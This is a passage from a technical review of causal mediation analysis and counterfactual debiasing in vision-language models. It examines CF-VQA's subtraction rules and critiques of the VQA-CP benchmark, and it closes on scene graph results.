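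A blank image can still favor a particular answer, because a black rectangle is also a picture of something black. Suppose a model is asked the color of the overripe bananas in a photograph, and it scores "black" at 5.0 and "yellow" at 4.5. When a black rectangle replaces the photograph, the scores are 4.0 and 3.0. Subtracting these leaves 1.0 for "black" and 1.5 for "yellow", so the correction changes the answer from "black", which is right, to "yellow", which is wrong. A grey rectangle would penalize "grey" instead.

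An effect is measured relative to a reference that the researcher has to choose, and probably no choice is neutral. Accuracy on a rearranged test can't settle the choice, since a reference that merely penalises common answers can also improve accuracy. It is more informative to compute the effect under several defensible references and check whether the corrected answer stays the same.

### One person, two treatments

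With people, a deeper difficulty remains even when everyone agrees on the reference, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) illustrates this with a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. The workshops might reduce depression by helping people find work, which is the indirect path, or in other ways. Here Y(x, M(x*)) is the level of depression a person would have after the workshop invitation, but with the employment status they would have had after the booklet. As in Pearl's aspirin example, the two values come from conditions that can't both be observed in one person, so how they are related cannot be learned from any data, experimental or otherwise.

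Statisticians usually fill the gap with the cross-world independence assumption:

Y(x, m) is independent of M(x*), for every value m of the mediator.

In the trial, this means that whether someone would have found a job after the booklet carries no information about how depressed that person would be after the workshop, with employment fixed at either value. (Researchers often require this only among people with the same background characteristics.) If treatment is random and no hidden factor influences both mediator and outcome in the ordinary way, the average of the mixed quantity is then

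E[Y(x, M(x*))] = Σ E[Y | x, m] · P(m | x*), summed over m.

One takes the workshop group's average depression at each employment status and weights it by how common that status is in the booklet group.

The main objection is that no experiment can test the assumption. Andrews and Didelez (2020) add in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that researchers often adopt it without noticing, because the usual way of turning a causal graph into equations gives each variable an independent error term, which implies the assumption. The assumption generally fails if treatment changes a third variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. For example, workshops may raise people's confidence, which helps them find work (the mediator) and also improves their mood (the outcome). Measuring confidence doesn't fix this. Some critics reject the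 effect itself because they think a causal claim should refer to something one could do.

Andrews and Didelez also construct a case with no such third variable. Knee surgery improves quality of life, partly by increasing walking speed. A hypothetical gene slows walking in people who have not had surgery, but it cannot affect an artificial joint. The gene also worsens surgical scars, which lower quality of life. Since the gene doesn't affect walking speed after surgery, and without surgery affects quality of life only through walking speed, neither group has a hidden common cause of walking speed and quality of life. But people who would walk slowly without surgery also tend to be those who would scar badly with it, and Y(x, M(x*)) depends on both.

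They simulated 327,680 combinations of plausible parameter values to see how much this could distort results. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula's estimate differed from the true direct effect by at most about 0.04, which was almost 70% of the effect. For a continuous outcome, the error reached about three residual standard deviations.

### Bounds, and effects that avoid the mixture

Without the independence assumption, data still limit the possible values of the natural direct effect. Suppose half of untreated patients have the mediator, and the recovery rate under treatment is 0.5 at either mediator value. Under independence, the recovery rate for the mixed quantity is also 0.5. Without independence, that rate could be as high as 1, if every patient's untreated mediator value is one at which that patient recovers under treatment, or as low as 0, if no patient's is. If half of untreated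 patients recover, the natural direct effect could therefore be anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5.

Rovai (2026), in *WorldKernel*, computes such a range for an invented case in which treatment, mediator and outcome each take two values. A person's mediator can respond to treatment in four ways, and the outcome can respond to treatment and mediator in sixteen, which makes 64 types of person. Rovai fixed the results of every possible experiment, including those that set the mediator directly, and searched all the mixtures of types that would produce them. Across these mixtures, the natural direct effect ranged from −0.381 to +0.187. Since they all give the same experimental results, a larger trial could not determine even the sign of the direct effect.

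Rovai then generated 300 random models of this kind, and assuming cross-world independence gave the wrong sign in 27% of them. That rate depends on how Rovai sampled the models, and it does not estimate how often published studies go wrong.

Real trials can leave ranges that are just as wide. In *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data on 530 infants from a trial in which eating peanuts reduced the risk of peanut allergy from 13.7% to 1.9%. The mediator was a ratio of antibodies in the blood. The standard formula put the direct effect, the part not passing through the antibodies, at 0.066. If we assume only that treatment was random, the direct effect could be anywhere from −0.322 to 0.413. If we also assume there are no ordinary hidden common causes, the interval is mostly positive but still includes zero.

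Another response is to define a different effect. For an interventional effect, each person's mediator is set to a random draw from the values that similar people would have had under the reference, rather than to the value that person would have had. An experiment could in principle do this, but the result may not describe mediation. Suppose that treatment switches the mediator on for half the population, but the mediator doesn't affect their outcome. For the other half, the mediator determines the outcome, but treatment doesn't change the mediator. Treatment affects nobody's outcome through the mediator, so the natural indirect effect is zero. But random draws can give people in one half mediator values from the other. Treatment raises the mediator by 0.5 on average, and the mediator's average effect on the outcome is 0.5, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

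The gap of 0.25 follows a general rule in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024). For a randomised treatment and a two-valued mediator, the natural total indirect effect minus its interventional version is the covariance, across people, between the treatment's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on the outcome under treatment. In their simulations, the two versions sometimes had opposite signs. In an illustrative analysis of a housing-voucher experiment, they estimated a total effect on mental health of 0.084, while the interventional direct and indirect effects added up to 0.002. Applied researchers tend to overlook the distinction, and Yu and colleagues cite a review in which all 16 studies of interventional effects blurred it.

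Separable effects instead require the treatment to have two components, one acting only on the mediator and the other acting on the outcome without passing through it. If peanut products could be made with either component alone, a trial with four groups could compare all the combinations, and no participant would need an outcome defined by two incompatible treatments. Chen and Lin found that the separable indirect effect can be nonzero even when the mediator transmits no effect for any individual, unless one makes the stronger assumption that each component acts only through its own path in every person, which is also untestable. They conclude that one has to choose between a testable assumption and a result that reliably indicates mediation. Breum and colleagues proved that with randomisation alone, the bounds for natural and separable effects coincide, so the choice hardly affected the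 uncertainty in the peanut trial.

### What a network makes computable

With a network, an analyst can produce the mixed state by inserting a stored mediator value. This gives Y(x, M(x*)) for the individual input, so the analyst needs no assumption about how outcomes and mediators pair up across a population. The run on the reference also leaves no trace in the model that could affect the run on the real input. (If the model chooses its words at random, the analyst has to fix the random numbers or average many runs.)

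A model with separate branches also satisfies the condition behind separable effects, because we can give the real question to the question-only branch and the reference input to the combined branch. The four runs in the banana example correspond to the four groups in the imagined peanut trial.

Some runs that researchers call counterfactual use ordinary inputs rather than mixtures. For example, when a vision-language model is given the real question with a blank picture, the question travels along every path. Subtracting that output from the output with the real picture measures what the picture adds when the question is present on every path. It also removes anything the shared layers compute from the question alone, which subtracting only the question's direct effect would leave in.

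In statistics, an effect is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together fix its value. A network's direct effect can be computed outright, but its value depends on the chosen reference, so two analysts with different references can get different values and both be right about the same model. The value also depends on the causal graph. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the researcher decides which activations count as the mediator. Choosing activations in a different layer can change the direct effect, because information that bypassed the old mediator may pass through the new one.

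The graph of an ordinary network has no causal links among its inputs, though such links matter in many real problems. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of predicting income from education, job role and socioeconomic status. In society, status affects education and job role, but in the network, changing one input leaves the others as they were. If one looks only at inputs and output, every effect is therefore direct. An analyst could correctly report that status has no indirect effect on the network's predicted income, but the report would be badly misleading about how status affects people's actual incomes.

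The causal graph for visual question answering similarly lacks an arrow from the photograph to the question. People tend to ask about things they can see, and Niu and colleagues note that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a …" was right almost 90% of the time on an early dataset. A model that receives the photograph and the question separately has no path for this influence. Replacing the photograph with a blank leaves the question unchanged, even though someone asked it because of what was in the photograph.

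Reddy and colleagues add the missing causal links between inputs to the network. For each input that has causes among the other inputs, a small learned function predicts it from those causes. Training alternates between training the main network on the real inputs and training the whole system with the predicted inputs in their place, with a penalty when predictions differ from the data. Changing a person's status now also changes their predicted education and job role, so the network has an indirect effect that can be measured.

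The added arrows reduced the average error in estimated total effects from 0.08 to 0.06 on artificial data with known equations. The error fell from 0.08 to 0.04 for a variable that acts only through other inputs and stayed at 0.10 for one that causes no other input, as one would expect if the arrows were responsible. On protein-signalling data, the error was 0.22, compared with 0.32 for the best rival method. On a lung-cancer dataset, it was 0.54 compared with 0.56, a difference well within the variation between runs.

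These arrows are claims about the world, so they bring back some of the difficulty that was absent with networks. The method assumes that no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, and someone has to supply the graph. For a dataset on cars' fuel consumption, Reddy and colleagues drew the graph from their knowledge of the subject and checked each arrow by asking GPT-3.5. They had no independent record of the true graph, so their lower error on that dataset shows closer agreement with the graph they drew.

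## Benchmark tests with shifted answers in visual question answering

Much of the later work on subtracting a shortcut's path starts from CF-VQA, the model that Niu and colleagues built in 2020 to fit their causal graph. It is small by today's standards and picks its answers from a fixed list, but it is still worth studying closely because the published results separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the training before it.

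### The rearranged dataset

Most of those results are on VQA-CP v2, the larger of two datasets that Agrawal and colleagues rearranged. "CP" stands for "changing priors". A prior is how often each answer is right for a type of question, regardless of the picture. The dataset sorts questions into 65 types by their opening words, and has about 438,000 questions for training and 220,000 for testing.

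The rearrangement broke the link between training answers and test answers, but the test set has its own regularities. *A Robust Dual-debiasing VQA Model based on Counterfactual Causal Effect* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that answering "yes" to every test question that begins "Do you" gives 95% accuracy, and answering "1" to every "How many" question gives 60%. A model that gave these answers would do well on such questions without using the images.

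Researchers usually also report a score on the ordinary split of VQA v2, the dataset from which VQA-CP v2 was made. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, so the wording of a yes-or-no question helps little in predicting the answer.

### How CF-VQA trains and subtracts

For each possible answer, the question-only branch gives a score z_q, the image-only branch gives z_v, and the combined branch gives z_k. A fusion function h turns the three into one score. Niu and colleagues tried two such functions, where σ is again the sigmoid:

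SUM: h = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

HM: h = log [P / (1 + P)], where P = σ(z_q) · σ(z_v) · σ(z_k)

(HM, short for "harmonic", is the "product" design in the comparison of references above.)

Training applies the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, to the fused score, to z_q alone and to z_v alone. The loss on z_q trains the question-only branch to learn the link between wording and answer. Once that branch gives "yellow" a high score for bananas, the fused prediction is already nearly right on most banana questions. Those questions then change the combined branch very little, so it is less likely to learn the link itself. Some of the shortcut may therefore disappear during training, before any subtraction.

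A fourth loss adjusts only the constant c, which stands in for a missing branch score. This divergence loss, mentioned earlier, makes the answer probabilities in the reference run (where z_v and z_k are both c) resemble those in the full run, so that neither run dominates the subtraction. At test time the model then picks the answer with the highest

TIE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

The image-only score z_v appears in the first term but not in the second. The rule removes the direct effect of the question and keeps the direct effect of the image.

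### Two earlier methods as PIE rules

Before CF-VQA, the usual practice was to train with a question-only branch and delete it for testing. RUBi does this, and as shown earlier, its test-time ranking is a ranking by PIE. The same holds for Learned-Mixin, which Christopher Clark and colleagues published in 2019. Its fusion function is

h = log σ(z_k) + g · log σ(z_q)

where g is a weight that the network computes from the combined features, so that it can lean on the wording more for some questions than for others. To get PIE, one sets the question's score to c in both runs. What remains is log σ(z_k) plus terms that are the same for every answer. Since log σ(z_k) rises whenever z_k does, the order of the answers is the order of z_k, which is what Learned-Mixin uses.

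TIE gives a different ranking. Apart from a constant, it is

log σ(z_k) + (g − g*) · log σ(z_q)

where g* is the weight under the reference input. If g is larger than g*, part of the question's preference survives the subtraction. If g is smaller, the preference turns round, and the answers that the wording makes unlikely gain the most. Niu and colleagues found that the best value of g* raised Learned-Mixin's accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set by over 8 points. Their divergence loss failed to find that value, though, so in practice one would have to know the test scores to choose it.

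For RUBi, replacing PIE with TIE raised overall accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69%. Accuracy rose from 68.65% to 89.90% on yes-or-no questions and from 20.28% to 32.39% on number questions. It fell from 43.18% to 42.01% on the remaining questions, which the benchmark calls "other" and which include those about colours, such as the colour of bananas.

### What the subtraction added

The comparison of deletion and subtraction is cleanest for CF-VQA itself, because both start from the same trained network. These are the VQA-CP v2 results with UpDn, a widely used base model that attends to objects detected in the picture:

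| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated UpDn | 37.69% | 43.17% | 12.53% | 41.72% |
| SUM, single-input branches deleted | 47.29% | 72.26% | 12.54% | 43.74% |
| SUM, subtraction | 53.55% | 91.15% | 13.03% | 44.97% |
| HM, single-input branches deleted | 47.97% | 69.19% | 18.80% | 44.86% |
| HM, subtraction | 49.74% | 74.81% | 18.46% | 45.19% |

Training with the extra branches and then deleting them adds about 10 points under both SUM and HM. Subtraction adds 6.3 points under SUM and 1.8 under HM. The scores in the table imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes-or-no, 15% ask for a number and 56% are "other". At those proportions, yes-or-no questions account for 5.5 of the 6.3 points from subtraction under SUM. Most of the rest comes from the 1.2-point rise on "other" questions.

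Under SUM, subtraction improved two other base models by similar amounts, 6.2 and 6.8 points. With one of them, S-MRL, accuracy on "other" questions rose by 3.65 points, so the gain doesn't always come only from yes-or-no questions. The gain also doesn't depend on the image-only branch. When Niu and colleagues left that branch out, UpDn with SUM scored 47.10% with deletion and the same 53.55% with subtraction.

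CF-VQA may not have improved accuracy on "other" questions. Its score of 44.97% is higher than the 41.72% in the table, which comes from Niu and colleagues' own run of UpDn, but lower than UpDn's published score of 46.05%.

### How subtraction can reverse the question's preference

If the branches' scores were added directly, subtraction would rank answers much as deletion does. The extra gain under SUM must therefore come from the bend in the log-sigmoid curve, which can reverse the question's effect on the ranking, as one of the banana examples showed. The calculation below, which is not in the CF-VQA paper, applies the paper's formula to invented scores to show when this happens.

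Suppose c is 0, the question's wording gives "yes" a score of 3 and "no" a score of 0, and the other two branches together give each answer 4. The picture then supports both answers equally.

| Answer | Full run | Reference run | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | log σ(7) = −0.001 | log σ(3) = −0.049 | 0.05 |
| "no" | log σ(4) = −0.018 | log σ(0) = −0.693 | 0.67 |

As with the bananas, the answer with less support from the wording wins.

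If the other branches instead give −4 to each answer, TIE is −1.26 for "yes" and −3.33 for "no", so the answer that the wording favours scores higher again. In general, when the other branches give two answers equal evidence, TIE under SUM is higher for the answer with less support from the question if that evidence is above 2c, and for the answer with more support if it is below 2c. The two scores are equal only when the evidence is exactly 2c.

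Evidence from the image may not be enough to reverse this. However strongly the image supports "yes" in the first example, the TIE of "yes" can't exceed 0.05, because the log-sigmoid never rises above zero. Suppose the other branches give 10 to "yes" and 0.5 to "no". The full run correctly answers "yes", but TIE is 0.05 for "yes" and 0.22 for "no", so the correction changes the answer to "no".

HM shifts TIE in the same direction as SUM, but by less. If z_v and z_k are both 2 for each answer and everything else is as in the first example, TIE is 0.79 for "yes" and 0.92 for "no", a gap of 0.13 compared with 0.63 under SUM.

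RUBi can also reverse the preference, but under the opposite condition. Its TIE multiplies z_k − c by the question's gate, so when z_k is below c, the answer with the larger gate gets the lower score. For example, if z_k is 3 for both answers, c is 5, and the gates are 0.9 and 0.3, the scores are −1.8 and −0.6.

How often such reversals happen depends on a trained model's scores and its value of c, so we need evidence from trained models, not just the formula, to work out how much of CF-VQA's accuracy comes from them.

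### The case against the benchmark

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, argued that VQA-CP no longer measured what it was built to measure. For each kind of question, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set, and most methods exploited this, deliberately or not. The dataset also has no validation set, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set, which favours settings that make a model invert the training frequencies.

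To demonstrate the problem, they built methods with no practical use. One looks up how often each answer occurred in training for questions with the same opening words, inverts those frequencies, and uses them as weights to draw an answer at random. It ignores the picture and the rest of the question, yet it scored 83.25% on yes-or-no questions and 49.30% on number questions, both higher than any published method in their comparison. On "other" questions it scored 0.02%.

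Another method takes an ordinary trained model and rules out its top-scoring answer, which raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 42.98% to 82.44%. A third method, closer to published ones, trains the model on extra copies of the questions paired with random pictures and penalises it for giving the right answer to these. With a heavy penalty, it reached 55.37% overall, slightly more than CF-VQA's best result of 55.05%.

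Teney and colleagues note that a simple classifier can sort questions into the three categories with more than 99% accuracy, so one could use the untreated model for "other" questions, where it scored 43.95%, and inverted random guesses for the rest. With the weights above, this combination would score about 56%, again higher than CF-VQA, although it has no new ability.

### Does accuracy on VQA v2 answer the objection?

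Niu and colleagues argue that CF-VQA does not over-correct. If it merely reversed the question's preference among answers, it should do badly on VQA v2, where the answers haven't shifted. With UpDn and SUM, it scored 63.54% there, compared with 63.48% for UpDn alone. By contrast, a version of Learned-Mixin with an added entropy penalty reached 52.01% on VQA-CP v2 but only 56.35% on VQA v2. With S-MRL, however, CF-VQA lowered accuracy on VQA v2 from 63.10% to 60.94%.

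The problem with this reply, which Teney and colleagues raise about the practice in general, is that the VQA v2 score comes from a different copy of the model, retrained on VQA v2. In that dataset, a question's wording barely favours "yes" or "no", so the question-only branch gives the two answers similar scores. If z_q is the same for both, the subtraction treats them identically and there is no preference to reverse. We would therefore expect stable accuracy on VQA v2 both from a harmless correction and from one that reverses whatever preference it finds.

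The VQA v2 results even contain a hint of reversal. CF-VQA scored 91.15% on yes-or-no questions in the shifted test and 82.51% on those in VQA v2. Better use of the pictures should raise the shifted-test score towards the VQA v2 score, but it's hard to see why it would raise the score nearly nine points above that.

Teney and colleagues recommend a better check, which is to hold out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training data and test the *same* trained model on them. The held-out questions have the training frequencies and the test questions have roughly the inverse, so a model that follows either pattern will do well on one set and badly on the other. Niu and colleagues report such scores in their supplement:

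| Method | All, shifted test | All, held-out | Yes/no, shifted test | Yes/no, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated UpDn | 38.82% | 64.73% | 42.98% | 79.45% |
| Inverted random guesses | 31.81% | 24.35% | 83.25% | 55.36% |
| Favourite answer forbidden | 40.61% | 30.90% | 82.44% | 44.12% |
| Random pictures, heavy penalty | 55.37% | 54.24% | 83.89% | 64.22% |
| CF-VQA, SUM with S-MRL | 55.05% | 57.86% | 90.61% | 66.24% |
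| CF-VQA, HM with UpDn | 49.74% | 65.47% | 74.81% | 79.09% |

The first four rows are from Teney and colleagues, whose version of UpDn differs a little from the one that Niu and colleagues ran. (The supplement has two more rows, for SUM with UpDn and HM with S-MRL, but they carry each other's shifted-test scores. Going by those scores, SUM with UpDn got 75.76% on held-out yes-or-no questions. Going by the printed labels it got 66.32%, which is closer to the other SUM result and seems more likely.)

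SUM looks much like the random-picture method. It does 24 points better on yes-or-no questions when the answers have shifted than when they haven't, which suggests that a good part of its headline score comes from favoring answers that were rare in training. HM, by contrast, gained about 11 points on the shifted test and lost nothing on the held-out questions. It scored 75% and 79% on two sets with opposite answer frequencies, which no fixed preference for the common or rare answer could achieve, so it must be using the pictures more than the untreated model does.

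That is good evidence for CF-VQA but only weak evidence that subtraction helps. Under HM, the model scored 47.97% with the branches deleted, and subtraction added only 1.8 points. Most of the improvement that remains after the check therefore comes from training with a question-only branch, which RUBi and Learned-Mixin also do. Subtraction contributed most in the design that does badly on held-out questions.

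### Changing the training data instead

The highest scores at the time came from methods that change the training data. Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing (CSS) hides important words or objects in training examples and adjusts the answers to match. It reached 58.95% on VQA-CP v2. Mutant, which alters important words and objects to create new examples, reached 61.72%.

Niu and colleagues list these results but decline to compare them directly with their own. VQA-CP tests whether a model trained on biased data can avoid repeating the bias, and methods of this kind remove much of the bias from the data first. Excluding them from the comparison is reasonable for a benchmark, but the distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants a model that uses the images and can make the extra training data.

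A high score doesn't prove much for methods like CSS and Mutant, since Teney and colleagues designed a method of the same family, which uses random pictures, to expose the benchmark's flaws. CSS and Mutant both score a little over 49% on number questions, about the same as inverted guessing. Their results on "other" questions are more convincing, because blind guessing has little chance of success among a thousand or more answers, so Teney and colleagues advise judging methods on those questions alone. CSS scored 48.21% on them and Mutant 50.78%, compared with 46.05% for the published UpDn and 44.97% for CF-VQA. On VQA v2, CSS scored 3.6 points lower than UpDn, and Mutant 0.9 points lower.

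### Adding a bias from the image, or a second one from the question

Later methods kept the subtraction and extended the causal graph. In *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023) objected that CF-VQA addresses language bias but leaves vision bias in place. In their example, CF-VQA answers "cat" to the question "Is she eating?" about a picture of a woman and a cat. This fits CF-VQA's formula, which keeps the direct effect of the image-only branch.

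Their model, Possible Worlds VQA, has the same three branches and a new fusion function that sums three products of the branches' sigmoids. They are less clear about what they subtract. The subtracted term in their derivation contains the real image score, which would also remove the image's direct effect, but the rule they state for testing replaces that score with c, as in CF-VQA. If they used the stated rule, the two models differ at test time only in the fusion function.

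Possible Worlds VQA scored 59.06% with UpDn, 5.5 points more than CF-VQA. All of that gain comes from number questions, where accuracy rose from 13.03% to 52.89%, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by almost three points. Vosoughi and colleagues present this as progress on an open problem, but always answering "1" would get 60% of the "How many" questions right. A model that had learned to count should also do better on VQA v2, where the answers haven't shifted, but theirs scored 43.90% on number questions, compared with 43.96% for CF-VQA. The researchers also tried 11 settings of a free parameter in the fusion function and kept the best, presumably judged on the test set.

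Song and colleagues split language bias into two parts. A question-only branch captures links between particular words and answers, as in CF-VQA. A second branch takes only the question type as input and returns how often each answer occurred with that type in training. Their method, DCCE, subtracts the direct effects of both branches. It reached 59.12% accuracy. Ranking answers by PIE instead of TIE gave 56.14%, with nearly all of the difference on yes-or-no questions.

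Their tests of the separate branches show that a model can score nearly 59% on VQA-CP v2 and still do worse than chance on yes-or-no questions elsewhere. With only the question-kind branch, TIE scored 58.93% on VQA-CP v2, almost as much as the full method. On VQA v2 the same design scored 49.96%, some 13 points below UpDn. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 89.02% in the shifted test but 51.52% on VQA v2, where random guesses by Teney and colleagues got about 65%. (Guessing beats 50% because the benchmark gives credit for any answer that enough annotators gave.) Ranking by PIE did hardly better, at 53.18%, so the damage must arise in training rather than in the subtraction.

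Adding the question-only branch brought VQA v2 accuracy back up to 61.01%. Song and colleagues take the remaining loss as a sign that their method works, because they attribute untreated models' higher VQA v2 scores to memorised bias, whereas Niu and colleagues had taken the absence of a loss as a sign that theirs works. If both outcomes count as success, VQA v2 accuracy can't be used to test whether a method works.

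### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the benchmark, mostly for methods that act during training. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) trains a separate network to capture the bias and reports 60.23% for its model, IOG-VQA. *QIRL* (2025) reports gains of up to 21.99 points on VQA-CP v2 and a gain of 1.44 points on VQA v2. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports the highest of these scores, 71.33%, but starts from LXMERT, a stronger base model than UpDn.

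The following table compares methods that share the UpDn base:

| Method | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated (published) | 39.74% | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% | 63.48% |
| CF-VQA, SUM | 53.55% | 91.15% | 13.03% | 44.97% | 63.54% |
| Possible Worlds VQA | 59.06% | 88.26% | 52.89% | 45.45% | 62.63% |
| DCCE, TIE | 59.12% | 91.12% | 45.74% | 46.11% | 61.01% |
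| CSS | 58.95% | 84.37% | 49.42% | 48.21% | 59.91% |
| Mutant | 61.72% | 88.90% | 49.68% | 50.78% | 62.56% |
| IOG-VQA | 60.23% | 89.14% | 42.66% | 50.43% | 63.93% |

The three methods that subtract at test time gained between 14 and 19 points overall, but on "other" questions none of them beat the published baseline by more than a tenth of a point. The methods that change the data or the training gained two to five points on those questions.

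*MedCFVQA* (Ye, Naseem and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to medical images, applying CF-VQA's subtraction to rearranged versions of two sets of questions about scans. Accuracy rose from 33.7% to 43.0% on the first rearranged set and from 73.5% to 75.5% on the second. It also rose on the ordinary versions, from 85.1% to 89.2% and from 56.3% to 57.4%. Gains on both kinds of split are encouraging, but the second rearranged set can't have been much of a test of shortcuts, since the untreated model scored 17 points higher on it than on the ordinary version.

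Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a more extreme split in *Cause-Effect Driven Optimization for Robust Medical Visual Question Answering with Language Biases*. For each kind of question, they divided the examples with the most common answer between training and test sets at a ratio of 39 to 1, and reversed the ratio for the second most common answer. If "yes" and "no" were equally common before the split, a model that always gave the answer that was rarer in training would be right on 97.5% of the test questions.

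On the closed questions (mostly yes-or-no) of one radiology dataset split in this way, the untreated model scored 15.33% and RUBi scored 86.13%. On the ordinary version of the dataset, the untreated model scored 76.47% and RUBi only 60.66%. Zhu and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the training of each branch and subtracts nothing at test time, scored 96.45% on the split and 73.16% on the ordinary version. Rearranging the questions cannot plausibly have made that model 23 points better at reading scans.

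They also tested their method on VQA-CE, which does not change the answer frequencies but identifies the questions on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. Accuracy on those questions was only slightly higher than UpDn's, at 35.71% compared with 33.91%, and accuracy on the easy questions fell from 76.69% to 71.03%.

Scores on the medical splits can't be compared across papers, even when the splits have the same name. For SLAKE-CP, *Dual Causal Inference* (2026) lists earlier methods at about 30–52% on closed questions and 13–19% on open ones. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the untreated model gets 6.42% on closed questions and 59.90% on open ones.

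*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, still recommends VQA-CP because drops in performance "directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning". This is roughly right for a model trained without debiasing. But a method that recovers the lost performance has not necessarily reduced shortcut learning, because it may have replaced one shortcut with another.

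### Measuring each model's own prior

Later work applies the subtraction rule to large vision-language models. *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (2026) presents CF-VQA's TIE alongside methods that subtract the scores a model gives when its image is altered. These models learn answer patterns from huge collections of text and images rather than from one benchmark's training set, so shifting the answers between that benchmark's training and test sets doesn't reliably make those patterns misleading.

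*Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes ViSiP-Bench, a test that directly measures a model's prior expectation. It first gives the model the question and the answer options without a picture and records the answer. It then adds the picture and counts how often the model repeats its first answer on the questions where that answer was wrong. The test judges each model against its own prior, and there is no training set whose answer frequencies a method could invert.

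The measure has a similar weakness. It covers only questions where the no-picture answer is wrong, so a model that always avoided that answer would get a perfect score. Subtracting the no-picture scores pushes a model away from that answer, whether or not it then picks the right one. ViSiP-Bench also reports accuracy on its filtered questions, which is harder to inflate, but with four options, ruling out one wrong answer still raises the success rate of blind guessing from 25% to 33%. A fair test of subtraction would include questions where the no-picture answer is right and count how many of those answers subtraction makes wrong.

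## Benchmark tests in image recognition, text classification and recommendation

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers tried the same kind of subtraction on tasks that don't involve answering questions. In these tasks, the unwanted path started from an object's name, a class's frequency, an annotator's habit or a product's popularity. The models are small by today's standards, but the published formulas are simple enough to work out what the subtraction did. In several cases, it did less than one would expect from the causal graph.

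### Relations between objects in a picture

A scene graph lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as "dog, standing on, surfboard". Models of this period often identified the objects well but described most relations with vague words, because annotators had used those words most. *A Causal Adjustment Module for Debiasing Scene Graph Generation* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that "on" makes up 34.8% of the relation labels in the usual version of Visual Genome, the standard dataset, while "carrying" makes up only 0.3%.

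Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, drew a graph in which the picture determines the visual features of two objects and the features determine the objects' labels. The relation then depends on the features, the labels and the region of the picture around the pair. The direct path from features to relation is the one to keep, since the dog's straight legs are what suggest "standing on". The labels are the mediator, and "dog" and "surfboard" by themselves favour "on". As in the captioning example, the shortcut runs through the mediator, so the effect to keep is the TDE:

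TDE = Y(x, z) − Y(x̄, z)

Here x stands for the real features of the two objects, x̄ for the average features in the training set, and z for the labels. The counterfactual run removes the appearance of the dog and the surfboard but keeps their labels and surroundings.

The main measure was mean recall. For each picture, the model lists its 100 most confident relations, and recall is the share of the annotated relations that appear in the list. Mean recall computes this separately for each of the 50 relations and then averages, so "carrying" counts as much as "on". Tang and colleagues also measured recall on combinations of subject, relation and object that never occur in training. Finally, they used people's captions to search for the matching picture among 1,000 scene graphs, and recorded the median rank of the right one (lower is better). These are the results for one widely used model,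 MOTIFS:

| Method | Mean recall, objects given | Mean recall, objects detected | Recall on unseen combinations, objects given | Median rank in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 15.8% | 6.8% | 14.5% | 155 |
| Rare relations weighted up in training | 21.9% | 9.8% | 0.9% | 159 |
| Feature branch alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 17.6% | 125 |
| TE | 29.0% | 9.6% | 18.1% | 100 |
| TDE | 29.1% | 9.8% | 18.2% | 91 |

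TDE nearly doubled mean recall when the model was given the correct objects. When the model had to detect the objects itself, TDE raised mean recall by three points, as did giving rare relations more weight in training. But that weighting severely hurt performance on unseen combinations and did not improve caption-based search, while TDE improved both. The search result is the most convincing, because a model that only replaced "on" with arbitrary rarer words should produce scene graphs that match the captions less well.

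It is less clear whether the causal graph explains the gain. TE uses a counterfactual run in which the labels change along with the features, so it removes only the model's general preference for some relations over others. TDE is supposed to remove the preference that comes from specific labels, such as "dog" and "surfboard". TE and TDE scored almost the same when the model was told what the objects were. They differed more when it received only the objects' outlines and had to name them. Recall on unseen combinations was then 2.0% for TE and 4.5% for TDE.

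The formula may explain why the labels mattered so little. The model behind these numbers adds the scores from the features, the labels and the surrounding region. The labels and the region are the same in both runs, so their scores cancel, leaving the feature branch's score minus its score for average features. Average features don't depend on the picture, so the subtracted score is roughly a fixed number for each relation. The feature branch alone reached 17.6%. By this reasoning, which is not in the paper, subtracting the fixed numbers accounts for 11.5 of the 13.3 points that TDE gained, and a table of 50 offsets could have replaced the counterfactual run.

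Tang and colleagues also tried a design in which the labels and region gate the features, so that the parts interact. Mean recall with the objects given rose by a similar amount, from 16.8% to 28.3%, and the median rank in the search improved from 143 to 72. Recall on unseen combinations rose only from 10.6% to 11.0%.

### Counting relations equally or by frequency

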